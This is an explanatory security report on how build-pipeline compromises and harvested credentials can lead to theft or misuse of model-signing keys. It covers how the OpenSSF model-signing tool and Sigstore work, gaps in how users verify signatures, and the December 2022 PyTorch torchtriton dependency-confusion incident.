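# Theft of model-signing keys from build and release systems: how harvested credentials lead to a signing key, and how to prevent it

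## Model-signing keys and the path to stealing them

Model signing means attaching a cryptographic signature to a machine-learning model's files so that anyone who receives them can check who published them and whether they have changed since. The publisher makes signatures with a private signing key, and everyone else checks them with the matching public key. This works only while the publisher alone can use the signing key, because a thief with a copy can make signatures indistinguishable from the publisher's.

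Software companies have signed their programs for decades, but signing models is a recent practice. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of an open-source library for signing models in April of that year. When a publisher automates its releases, signing happens in the build and release pipeline, the set of jobs that fetch dependencies and then produce, sign and publish the files. This puts the key, or at least the right to use it, in the same pipeline as a lot of third-party code.

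### What a signature proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) defines model signing as a process that creates a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. The publisher's tool hashes the model's files, turning each into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes. To check integrity, the recipient's tool hashes the files again, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature on the list against the public key. The signature also establishes the model's origin, because only somebody able to use the signing key could have made it.

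A valid signature shows that somebody able to use the signing key signed the model, but not that the publisher did. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, says a signature identifies "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed". If an intruder was in control at that moment, the signature is still valid.

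A signature also does not cover anything that happened before signing. CoSAI describes the guarantee as running from the time the producer assembles and signs the model to the time the consumer verifies it. A model trained on poisoned data still passes verification, as does one that a malicious conversion tool altered just before signing. Google attaches the same condition to its library, saying that users can trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". Signing gives no assurance about performance, fairness or robustness either. A publisher can include claims about these in the signed material, such as a benchmark score, and the signature then shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it. The score may still be wrong, and CoSAI's remedy in that case is for consumers to trust the signer less next time.

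Recipients have little besides the signature to help them tell whether a model has been tampered with. In an earlier post, Google warned that inspecting a model is not enough to detect injected bad behaviour, and compared the task to reverse-engineering a program to find malware.

A signature protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights or the container image but not the templates and metadata files, which people continue to edit. The attack in the paper works through these unsigned files, so an attacker can change a model's behaviour without a signing key. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs defeats the attack.

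### A small pipeline and its secrets

A small laboratory that publishes a language model might keep its code on GitHub. When an engineer marks a new version, GitHub starts a job on a runner, the machine that executes the pipeline's commands. The job installs a dozen Python packages, including a library for converting weights. It then fetches the trained weights from cloud storage, converts them into the format that users load, signs the resulting files and uploads everything to a public model hub such as Hugging Face.

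To do most of this, the job needs cloud storage credentials, a signing key, and a token for uploading to the hub. GitHub also issues it a token for the laboratory's own repository. These secrets end up in several places on or around the runner.

The upload token is probably in an environment variable, a named value that the job's programs can read. If the laboratory keeps the signing key as an ordinary file, the key is on disk while the job runs. GitHub's documentation page *Compromised runners* describes a less obvious copy on disk, created when a workflow inserts a secret directly into a command and the runner writes a script containing that secret. GitHub removes secrets from memory if the workflow does not refer to them, but a determined attacker can harvest the ones it does refer to, along with the job's own token. GitHub also blanks out secrets in the job's logs, but says this is not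 a real security boundary.

Pipeline credentials also turn up in source code, build logs and container layers, among other places, according to GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets. If an engineer commits a key to a repository by mistake, deleting the file does not remove the key from the repository's history.

A cloud role is a set of permissions that the cloud provider grants to a machine or job. The provider issues temporary credentials when the job requests them. This helps because the laboratory has no password to store. But malicious code on the runner can often request these credentials too, and while the job lasts it can do whatever the role permits.

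In this example, the conversion library and the signing command run on the same machine under the same account, so a package downloaded from the internet can access the signing key.

### Five steps to a false model with a valid signature

An attack on this pipeline can take five steps, and each has a precondition. If one precondition fails, that route is closed.

1. Malicious code runs. A machine in the pipeline, or an engineer's own computer, must fetch something the attacker controls and execute it.
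2. The code harvests credentials. The account under which it runs must be able to read them, and the machine must be able to send data out.
3. The credentials open further systems. They must still be valid when the attacker tries them, and they must permit more than the job they came from.
4. The attacker reaches the key or the right to use it. Either the key lies in readable form on a system the attacker controls, or the signing system accepts requests from an identity the attacker controls.
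5. The attacker gets a false artifact signed, and users accept it. The attacker needs a way to deliver the file, and the users' checks must demand nothing beyond what the attacker can supply.

An attacker who finds the key on the first machine can skip step 3.

Packages are a convenient way to meet the first precondition, because a pipeline installs them automatically and then runs their code. An attacker can get a malicious package into the pipeline through dependency confusion or by compromising a real package. In dependency confusion, the installer picks the wrong source. Suppose the laboratory keeps a private package for its conversion code. If an attacker publishes a package with the same name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, an installer that checks both places takes the attacker's. The attacker doesn't need anyone's password for this, and PyTorch's nightly builds were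 compromised this way in December 2022. With a compromised package, the installer fetches the right name from the right place, but the attacker has already broken into the real publisher's account or pipeline, as happened in 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to AI models.

A laboratory can prevent dependency confusion by configuring its installer to accept each private package name only from an approved source, but this does not protect against compromised packages. Package signatures give only limited protection against dependency confusion. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore, a service for signing with temporary keys, records who signed a file but not which registry delivered it. An attacker can put a valid signature on a package under their own identity, and only a check that the signer is the expected one would catch it.

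Malicious code does not always run after it is delivered. In November 2026 an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to push a credential stealer into tens of thousands of repositories. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that it ran and sent out secrets in more than 1,800 of them. If "tens of thousands" means at least twenty thousand, that is fewer than one in ten, but still a large number of pipelines. The campaign also shows that attackers can use stolen credentials to steal more.

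In step 2, the code can find only what the job can read. OWASP's *Top 10 CI/CD Security Risks*, a widely used list from a non-profit security foundation, rightly separates "dependency chain abuse" from "insufficient credential hygiene", because a pipeline can install a malicious package and lose very little if the job cannot read any secrets. GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that start when an outsider proposes a change from a copy of the repository. It also lets owners withhold a group of secrets until a reviewer approves the job. But a reviewer who approves a routine release also approves whatever its dependencies contain, so a malicious dependency can still reach those secrets.

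Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, reported in December that one attacker had taken more than 50,000 secrets, tokens and keys from over 400 organisations. That campaign targeted Node.js servers, so the figure shows the scale of credential harvesting but not the share that comes through packages. The malware in LiteLLM's October release collected SSH and GPG keys along with cloud logins, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). GPG is a common tool for signing software, so a thief may steal a signing key without having set out to get one.

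How far step 3 goes depends on how long a credential lasts and what it can access. The token that GitHub issues to a job covers one repository and expires when the job ends, although GitHub warns that an attacker can automate its use and act within a fraction of a second. A classic personal access token is far worse because it gives access to every repository its owner can reach, across all the owner's organisations. GitHub advises never using one in a workflow. The security firm CloudSEK observed that a malicious package can vanish within minutes while the credentials it copied stay usable for weeks or months, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that, in LiteLLM's case, a key exposed in May still worked in October.

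Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025), in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*, have written the fourth step down as formal rules, for a program that works out which attacks are possible against a given system. Their rule for keys is short:

`compromisedK(PrivateKey) :- compromisedH(H), wasPresent(PrivateKey, H)`

The sign `:-` means "if". A private key counts as compromised if some host H is compromised and the key was present on H. Under further rules, a certificate signed with a compromised key also counts as compromised, and software that users validate against that certificate counts as malicious. The first rule applies whether or not the attacker found the key. This is blunt, but it suits a defender, who can seldom show after a break-in that nobody read a particular file.

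Both conditions in the rule have to hold. If the laboratory moves its key off the runner and into a hardware security module, a device built to sign without releasing the key, a compromised runner no longer implies a compromised key. But under another rule from Soeiro and colleagues, an artifact counts as malicious if the process that generated it was compromised, regardless of where the key is kept. Signing in a separate, isolated job has the same limitation. The conversion library cannot read the key unless it breaks out of its own environment, but the signing job still takes the converted weights as input and will sign them even if the library has tampered with them.

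Models differ most from ordinary software at step 5. A stolen key is useful only if people check signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that although NVIDIA signs its catalogue, enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. An attacker whose victims don't check signatures can simply upload a bad model. In May 2026, somebody did much the same without needing OpenAI's signing key, using a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, copied its description almost word for word and carried a credential stealer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reported over 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the researchers who found the repository thought that count was almost certainly inflated.

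To deceive users who do check signatures, the attacker needs both a valid signature and a place to put the file. In the laboratory's pipeline, one job holds the signing key and the hub's upload token, so an attacker who steals that job's credentials can get both at once.

### Copying the key and misusing it

Step 4 can end in key extraction or signing misuse. In key extraction, the attacker copies the signing key from where the publisher stores it. In signing misuse, the attacker gets the publisher's own system to sign an unauthorised file without copying the key. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), the NIST white paper behind the bulletin, lists these as separate threats. Theft of the private key lets an attacker sign arbitrary code. Unauthorised code can also be signed because of an intrusion into the development or signing systems, an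 insider, or an honest mistake.

The distinction matters once the publisher discovers the breach. A copied key works on any computer, even after the publisher closes the security hole that exposed it. The thief can sign offline a month later without leaving a trace in the publisher's logs. The publisher can stop this only by revoking the key, which means declaring it invalid and making sure everyone who checks signatures learns of it. Cooper and colleagues warn that limited revocation mechanisms in some systems make key theft worse. They add that protecting a key is "paramount" where no certification authority vouches for it, because the key is hard to replace. The OMS format for model signatures permits keys without a certification authority, so some model publishers may face this problem.

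Misuse normally lasts only as long as the attacker's access, because the attacker has to send each false file through the publisher's system. Once the publisher evicts the intruder and cancels the stolen credentials, the attacker can get no new signatures. The system may also have kept a record of every request. However, an attacker who holds a long-lived cloud credential with permission to sign can call the signing service from anywhere until somebody cancels the credential, which may take months. Files the attacker has already had signed continue to verify after the access ends.

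Soeiro and colleagues describe a 2023 software case that looks like misuse rather than theft of a signing key, because no step required the attackers to copy one. The attackers had planted a backdoor in X_Trader, a trading program, and an employee of the telephone-software company 3CX installed the program on a personal computer. The malware helped them enter 3CX's systems through the employee's authenticated VPN connection. They then compromised the build environment and injected malicious code into the signed Windows and macOS versions of 3CX's desktop application.

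A case from outside software shows the damage a copied key can do. Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices for holding cryptocurrency, and uses a key to let buyers confirm that a device is genuine. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that a breach of the company's website exposed the key, which allowed counterfeit devices to pass the check. Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 wallets. A model publisher whose signing key was copied would have no devices to destroy, but its users would likewise be unable to rely on the key to tell genuine models from counterfeits.

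### Has anyone stolen a model-signing key?

Three searches, one of the web and two of the news, found no public report of a stolen model-signing key as of 4 December 2026. So few searches could have missed a report, and a theft could also have gone undisclosed or unnoticed, since copying a file leaves few traces.

The silence has several possible explanations, and the evidence does not show which is right. Few publishers sign models and few users check signatures, so the keys may not yet be worth much. Thieves also have quicker ways to profit from the credentials they harvest. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Business Standard that attackers resell stolen access to AI services, and that some victims ran up millions of dollars in charges before anyone noticed.

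The cases from ordinary software are still a good guide to the early part of the path. A laboratory that signs models installs packages from the same indexes as everyone else and runs its jobs on the same runners. The OMS format accepts the same kinds of keys and certificates that software publishers use, and a credential stealer can copy key files regardless of what they sign. Google's earlier post made this argument more generally, treating training as a build and training data as a dependency, both open to the same attacks.

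The comparison is weaker at the end of the path. Security firms often catch a malicious package within hours because it does something visible, such as sending data to a strange server. A model with slightly altered weights might do nothing visible and could stay in use much longer. More parties also tend to handle a model than a package. CoSAI wants a new signature each time somebody fine-tunes, compresses or converts a model. This is sensible for tracing the model's history, but it also increases the number of pipelines that hold a key or the right to use one.

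## How the OpenSSF tool signs a model and where the secret sits

CoSAI recommends that publishers sign with model-signing, a Python library that Google announced in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a library and command-line program for models of any format and size. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which formalised the signature format, OMS, in June 2025. Version 1.1.1 came out on 10 October 2025 and was still the latest in May 2026. The package's page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), labels it alpha software, although its developers promised a stable interface with version 1.0.

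The tool can sign with a raw key, a certificate, a key inside a cryptographic device, or Sigstore's temporary keys. All four methods produce the same kind of signature file, but they differ in which secret the pipeline has to hold, and so in what an attacker on the runner can steal.

### What the tool signs

A small model might have three files. The tool hashes each one and lists the digests. The digests in this example are invented and have six characters, while those from SHA-256, the usual hash function, have 64.

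| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | `7c41e0` |
| `config.json` | `b92f5a` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `03d8c6` |

The tool signs this list, called the manifest, instead of the files themselves, so it only has to sign a short text even if the weights total 140 gigabytes. It then saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file, `model.sig` by default, and leaves the model unchanged.

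The manifest inside that file is an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. An envelope in the DSSE format holds the statement and its signature. A Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope and adds whatever else a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the tool uses this bundle for every signing method, including those that don't otherwise involve Sigstore.

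Signing one manifest stops an attacker from mixing files. If a publisher signed each file separately, the attacker could combine new weights with an old tokenizer and every signature would still verify. A single hash over the whole model would also prevent this, but a user who needs only one of several file formats would have to download and hash all of them. With a manifest, the user can check just the files they need. The tool can also hash a very large file in pieces, several at a time.

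Suppose somebody then changes one setting in `config.json`. When a user verifies the model, the signature on the manifest passes, but one of the fresh digests differs from the list:

| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest on disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | `7c41e0` | `7c41e0` | Match |
| `config.json` | `b92f5a` | `41d7ce` | No match |
| `tokenizer.json` | `03d8c6` | `03d8c6` | Match |

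A single mismatch between the files and the manifest makes verification fail for the whole model. When Red Hat demonstrated this by deleting `config.json` from one of IBM's Granite models, the tool printed "Verification failed with error: Signature mismatch". The wording is slightly misleading, because the manifest's signature was still valid and only the files no longer matched the manifest. According to the project's release notes, Sigstore's *Releases*, the error has included details of the cause since version 1.1.0.

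The attacker cannot repair the mismatch by writing the new digest into the manifest, because the signature on the manifest then fails. Signing the altered manifest with another key doesn't help if the user checks the signature against the publisher's public key. But an attacker who has the publisher's private key can make a new manifest from the tampered files and sign it, so that every row of the table matches and the tool reports success.

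The manifest covers only the files it lists. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the model's directory but not in the manifest, and with it switched on, verification will not detect a file that an attacker has added. Users can also exclude paths from the check. IBM's *Signature verification* tells them to exclude two Git paths, which is harmless, but excluding a template would leave it as open to tampering as an unsigned one.

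Version 1.0 had a bug in its command-line tool. When verification failed, the tool also printed that verification had passed, and it exited with the code for success. Automated pipelines normally use that code to decide whether to continue, so a pipeline could have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, and anyone with a deployment script written for version 1.0 should check that the script no longer installs it.

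### Four places to keep the secret

| Method | Secret | Where it is | How long it lasts | What an attacker on the runner could take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key pair | Private key | A file the job can read | Until the publisher replaces it | The key |
| Certificate | Private key that matches the certificate | A file the job can read | Until the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it | The key |
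| PKCS #11 device | Private key and a PIN | The key in the device, the PIN on the runner | Until the publisher replaces them | The PIN, and signatures while the device is within reach |
| Sigstore | Temporary private key and an identity token | The signing job | About as long as it takes to sign one model | The token, or the ability to request one |

To sign with a raw key, the publisher generates a key pair and passes the private key file to the signing command. In the small laboratory's pipeline, the conversion library can also read that file. Keeping the key in GitHub's secret store and writing it to disk only for the release reduces the exposure between releases, but the library can still read the key during the release.

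The signing tool is third-party code from PyPI with eight listed dependencies, and this code runs in the process that opens the key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* advises people who install the tool for verification to check the package's hash first, to guard against tampered or lookalike packages. This check matters even more for publishers, because a malicious copy would have access to their key when they sign.

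A certificate ties a public key to a name. A certification authority can issue it, or the publisher can sign its own, though Red Hat notes that many organisations discourage self-signed certificates. In both cases the certificate is public but the private key is still stored in a file, so an attacker on the runner can steal it just as they could steal a raw key. The certificate's expiry date may limit how long the stolen key is useful, but only if verifiers enforce it.

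PKCS #11 is a standard interface that programs use to request signatures from a cryptographic device, such as a hardware security module. Version 1.1.0 of the OpenSSF tool added support for it as an optional extra. The publisher gives the tool an address that identifies the device and the key inside it, instead of a key file.

If the device has a PIN, the tool needs that too. It can read the PIN from the address or from a separate file, and malicious code on the runner can probably read it from the same place. PKCS #11 still prevents an attacker who has the PIN and can reach the device from copying the key, but the attacker can use the device to sign a false manifest, because the device cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

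The tool accepts only three standard types of elliptic-curve key from a device, so a publisher whose device holds an RSA key would need a new key. The project also offers a minimal container image that leaves out optional dependencies, including PKCS #11 support. A publisher who chooses this image to reduce the amount of third-party code near the signing process has to add some of that code back to use a hardware key.

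### How Sigstore signs without a stored key

Sigstore is the tool's default method. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it for every machine-learning pipeline, and Google gives the main reason, which is that the average developer does not want to manage keys and replace them after a compromise. In the laboratory's pipeline, signing with Sigstore would go as follows:

1. The signing job gets an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short-lived signed statement of which workflow is running. A person signing by hand logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft instead.
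2. The tool generates a temporary key pair on the runner.
3. The tool sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate is valid only for long enough to sign one model.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the temporary private key and discards the key.
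5. The signature and the certificate go into Rekor, a public log to which entries can only be added. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry.
6. The tool saves the certificate, the signature and the proof in `model.sig`, which the laboratory uploads with the model.

A user who downloads the model a year later can still verify it, even though the certificate has expired, because the log entry's timestamp shows that the laboratory signed while the certificate was valid. The user's tool checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the log contains the entry and that the certificate names the expected identity. It then hashes the files, as with any other method.

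Anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so the tool keeps out impostors by checking that the signer's identity is the expected one. It therefore requires the user to supply both that identity and the provider that vouched for it. The user needs to get both from a source the attacker does not control. If they appear only on the model's page on the hub, an attacker who can edit that page can replace them along with the model.

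For a GitHub workflow, the identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The laboratory's identity might end in `small-lab/model/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main`. A token from the workflow that runs its tests would give a different identity, so a model signed with that token would fail verification. IBM gives an email address as the expected identity for its Granite models. An email address is easier for users to recognise, but anyone who breaks into the account behind it can sign from any computer. With a workflow identity, only code running in the release workflow can request the token.

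Keyless signing leaves no long-term key on the runner to steal, so the secret to protect is the workflow's ability to request an identity token. Malicious code that runs during the signing job may be able to request a token just as the signing tool does. It can then get a certificate for its own key and sign a tampered model under the laboratory's identity, much as attackers signed malicious packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026.

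An attacker who signs with a publisher's identity leaves an entry in Rekor. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for their own identity, and has been developing a monitor that runs on GitHub Actions. Monitoring can reveal an attack only after the attacker has a working signature, and only if the publisher is watching. A false entry made during a genuine release may also be hard to spot, because it appears within minutes of the real one and under the same identity. The publisher would have to compare the entries with a list of what it meant to sign.

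Google's claim that the log rules out giving different users different versions of a model seems too strong. An attacker who can sign under the publisher's identity could log two versions and send one of them to a single victim, whose check would succeed because that version is in the log. The log lets the publisher discover the second version but does not stop the victim from running it.

Some publishers may not want a public record of every model they sign. Since version 1.1.0, the tool has let them use a private Sigstore installation with its own certification authority and log. But that authority needs a signing key too, so the organisation again has a long-lived key to protect. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* notes that publishers also fall back on ordinary keys or certificates for clusters cut off from the internet, which cannot reach Sigstore's public services.

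### Which publishers sign their models

NVIDIA is the most visible adopter of the format. It signs a model with a private key just before publishing it in the NGC catalogue with a "Signed" badge, and users check the signature against a public certificate. NVIDIA does not say in its announcement where it keeps the key, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether an attacker on a release machine could copy it.

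NVIDIA claims to sign everything it publishes in the catalogue, but it says in its security documentation only that it has started signing models, with complete coverage as an "eventual goal". The documentation may be older than the claim, or may include models from other publishers.

A signature in the catalogue shows only that NVIDIA published that copy. For example, NVIDIA signed Meta's Llama 3.1, but its signature does not prove that the weights reached NVIDIA unchanged from Meta.

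OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experimental prototype for signing models on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Model authors uploaded their models with their usual tools, and the hub signed them automatically through Sigstore, using the uploader's identity on the hub. The hub then verified the signature and displayed the result. This would remove most of the work for model authors, which could encourage adoption. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that developers' decisions to adopt signing depend strongly on how well it fits their workflow.

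If the hub automatically signs whatever arrives under the laboratory's account, the upload token becomes a signing credential. An attacker who steals the token can upload a tampered model and have the hub sign it, without needing to steal a separate key. Signing at upload also cannot detect changes made between training and upload. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible for this reason, and again at publication.

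Hugging Face used a different kind of signature when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it. Uploaders could sign their Git commits, but Hugging Face did not publish their public keys. The researchers found few of the keys elsewhere, so they had to rely on Hugging Face's own display of which signatures were valid. This arrangement is weak because a user who cannot get the key has to trust Hugging Face, which signing is supposed to make unnecessary.

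A publisher can use the OpenSSF format on Hugging Face without the site's help, since the signature is a file in the repository. IBM does this, and according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, it signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint it puts there. Red Hat documents how its customers can verify the Granite models it distributes.

### How many users check

A search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of the share of published models that are signed, or the share of users who verify signatures. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners about what encourages or discourages the use of Sigstore, which helps explain adoption but cannot measure it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* says publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release, but gives no count.

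NVIDIA's documentation suggests that verification is uncommon even where every model is signed. Its NIM containers, which package a model with the software to run it, automatically compare each downloaded file with a checksum. A checksum catches a damaged download but does not show who published the file. To verify the signature, the user follows a separate, tedious procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. The user identifies which version of the model the container uses, looks up its tag in a file inside the container, and downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate before running the check.

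The instructions also have users download the certificate from the same catalogue service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would succeed for a user who downloaded all three. Checking against a certificate saved earlier or obtained from another source prevents this.

Many users never receive the files that the publisher signed. Running a large model on an ordinary computer usually requires a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is often made by someone other than the publisher. Hugging Face (2026) reports that people who quantize and redistribute models now influence a meaningful portion of what typical users can run. Quantization changes the weights, so the new file's digest cannot match the one in the publisher's manifest.

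The person who quantizes the model can sign the result, but the signature shows only who made the file. To check whether the file came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the bytes.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could do that. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models, and excluded two that had no suitable file. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough information to repeat the conversion reliably. They all omitted the build environment, such as the compiler settings and processor type, and the GGUF format has no field for it. These details matter because processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, which changes the stored weights.

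Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories bit for bit on one common type of processor, once they had worked out the missing compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model. The figure of 0 out of 198 therefore does not mean that nobody could ever check these files, nor is it a count of unsigned models. They propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs, including a hash of the original weights, so that others can repeat the quantization. Until that happens, the original publisher's signature is of little use to people who run somebody else's quantized copy.

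### What a stolen key is worth when few people check

A stolen signing key is probably of little use today to an attacker who wants as many victims as possible on an open hub, because the attacker can upload a bad model where nobody checks signatures.

Users who check signatures may still accept the wrong model, even if no key was stolen. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a rollback attack, in which someone who controls the storage replaces a model with an older version that the publisher also signed. The old signature is genuine, so checking only the signer does not detect the swap, and the victim runs a model whose flaws may since have become public. A verifier can prevent this by also requiring a particular model name and version. The attacker can also try deleting the signature file, which works if the verifier only warns about a missing signature and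 starts the model anyway.

However, the few users who check signatures are likely to be unusually valuable targets. IBM says it signs its models for "security-conscious users", and NVIDIA describes signature checks as a requirement for some organisations. An attacker cannot reach these organisations with an unsigned upload. Their checks may also run automatically, as Red Hat sells a version of a tool that verifies models before they start on a cluster. If an attacker signs a tampered model with the stolen key, such a system will approve it without human review.

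If a hub verifies each model once and shows a badge, as Kaggle's prototype did, many users may rely on that one check without running the tool themselves. An attacker with the signing key and upload access would also get the badge.

A signing key may become more valuable during its lifetime if more operators start verifying signatures. One reason not to verify has been the time it takes to hash a large model, but the delay depends mostly on when the hashing happens. In tests for *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, hashing a 140-gigabyte model after downloading it added 53% to the delivery time, or about 20 minutes. Hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%. These tests used one machine and did not measure the signature check itself, but they suggest that hashing time need not keep operators from checking every download.

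The same paper proposes building verification into KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters, so that models that fail the check don't start. The project's maintainers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. If operators adopt checks like this, attackers can no longer simply upload an unsigned model or delete the signature, so a stolen key becomes more useful to them. A raw key copied today would still work then unless the publisher had replaced it, but a temporary Sigstore key would have become useless when its certificate expired.

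## PyTorch nightly, December 2022: dependency confusion and harvested files

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, publishes a test build every night on its own package index. In the last week of December 2022, people who installed the Linux build with pip, Python's standard installer, also received a credential stealer. In a dependency confusion attack, somebody had uploaded the stealer to PyPI as `torchtriton`, the name of one of PyTorch's own dependencies.

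### Where the technique came from

Security researcher Alex Birsan made dependency confusion widely known in February 2021. According to Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), he was reading the dependency list of a public PayPal project when he noticed names that did not exist on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. The names belonged to PayPal's private packages, and he wondered which package an installer would download if a public one had the same name.

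Birsan got his code into Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies this way. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, noted that the technique worked with the JavaScript, Python and Ruby installers, and that Birsan had earned over $130,000 in bug bounties. Naked Security's *How one man silently infiltrated dozens of high-tech networks* (2021) put "attack" in quotation marks because this was research.

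The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists pip's part in the problem as *CVE-2018-20225*. Pip installs the highest version number it finds, even if the user wanted a private package. The entry is labelled "disputed" because pip is meant to work this way and the user is responsible for configuring it safely. After Birsan's disclosure, organisations fixed the problem one repository or one build at a time, according to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, a catalogue entry from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). PyTorch's nightly builds were still exposed almost two years after the disclosure.

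### How pip chooses between two indexes

*PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, by adamcysec, reproduces the command for installing the nightly build. The command's `--extra-index-url` option made pip search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI, and `--pre` allowed it to install pre-release versions.

pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* explains what happens next. Pip collects every file with the right package name from all the indexes, discards those that don't suit the machine or the request, and sorts the rest to find the best one. In most cases the best is the highest version. The manual for pip is explicit that "there is no priority in the locations that are searched".

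Safety CLI's *Torchtriton* lists two malicious versions on PyPI, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0, and dates the latter 30 December. PyTorch's disclosure does not give the version number of the genuine package, so this table shows the choice for four assumed numbers:

| Genuine version (assumed) | If PyPI offers only 2.0.0 | If PyPI offers 2.0.0 and 3.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A development build of 2.0.0 | Malicious 2.0.0 | Malicious 3.0.0 |
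| 2.0.0 | Tie | Malicious 3.0.0 |
| 2.0.0 with a local label, such as `2.0.0+abc123` | Genuine | Malicious 3.0.0 |
| 4.0.0 | Genuine | Genuine |

A local label marks a publisher's own build of a version. *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024), a draft proposal on how installers should handle several indexes, explains that a labelled version outranks the same version without a label, and that PyPI does not accept labelled versions.

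If 3.0.0 first appeared on 30 December and the list is complete, only 2.0.0 can have reached users earlier in the week. In that case, the genuine package must have ranked no higher than a plain 2.0.0. The table is also based on the assumption that the nightly build accepted any version of `torchtriton`. If the build had required one exact labelled version, nothing on PyPI could have matched it.

PyTorch instead said that pip installed the malicious package because PyPI "takes precedence". *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, repeats this explanation. PyTorch links the phrase to a pip issue, but *How to handle Security blocking PyPi.org*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, shows that the issue is a request for pip to add a priority order. PyTorch therefore described the result correctly but not its usual cause, which is that PyPI's package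 has a higher version number.

The exception is when two indexes offer the same version. Pip's manual treats any source of the chosen version as acceptable and doesn't specify which one pip will use. In the forum thread on *PEP 766*, the proposal's author says the source is officially undefined but predictable in practice. If the genuine version was a plain 2.0.0, PyPI may really have taken precedence for part of the week.

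Listing a private index first does not prevent dependency confusion, though a literal reading of PyTorch's explanation might suggest that it does. For *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, Brabban published a harmless package as version 0.0.1 on a private index and as 1.0.0 on PyPI. Pip installed the PyPI version whichever index came first.

### What happened between 25 and 30 December

PyTorch learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December and published a warning the next day. It told anyone who had installed the Linux nightly build with pip since 25 December to uninstall it. The stable releases were not affected.

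The malicious program ran when other code imported the `triton` package, not on installation, and PyTorch said this import does not happen by default. Wiz's own description includes this condition, so its statement that everyone who downloaded the nightly build that week infected their machine is too strong. But a user in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* pointed out that many people were trying the nightly builds for TorchDynamo, part of the new compiler in PyTorch 2.0. That compiler uses Triton to generate GPU code, so these users were probably the most likely to run the malware.

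Once running, the program collected:

- the machine's name, the current user and folder, and the DNS servers in use
- all environment variables
- `/etc/hosts` and `/etc/passwd`, which list known machines and user accounts
- the user's Git configuration and the files in `.ssh`, where SSH keys are normally kept
- the first 1,000 files in the home directory

The malware skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more. It sent everything else out through a particular outside DNS server, in encrypted DNS queries (computers normally use DNS to look up internet addresses). Limiting the runner to its organisation's own DNS server would probably have stopped this transfer, even with the malware running.

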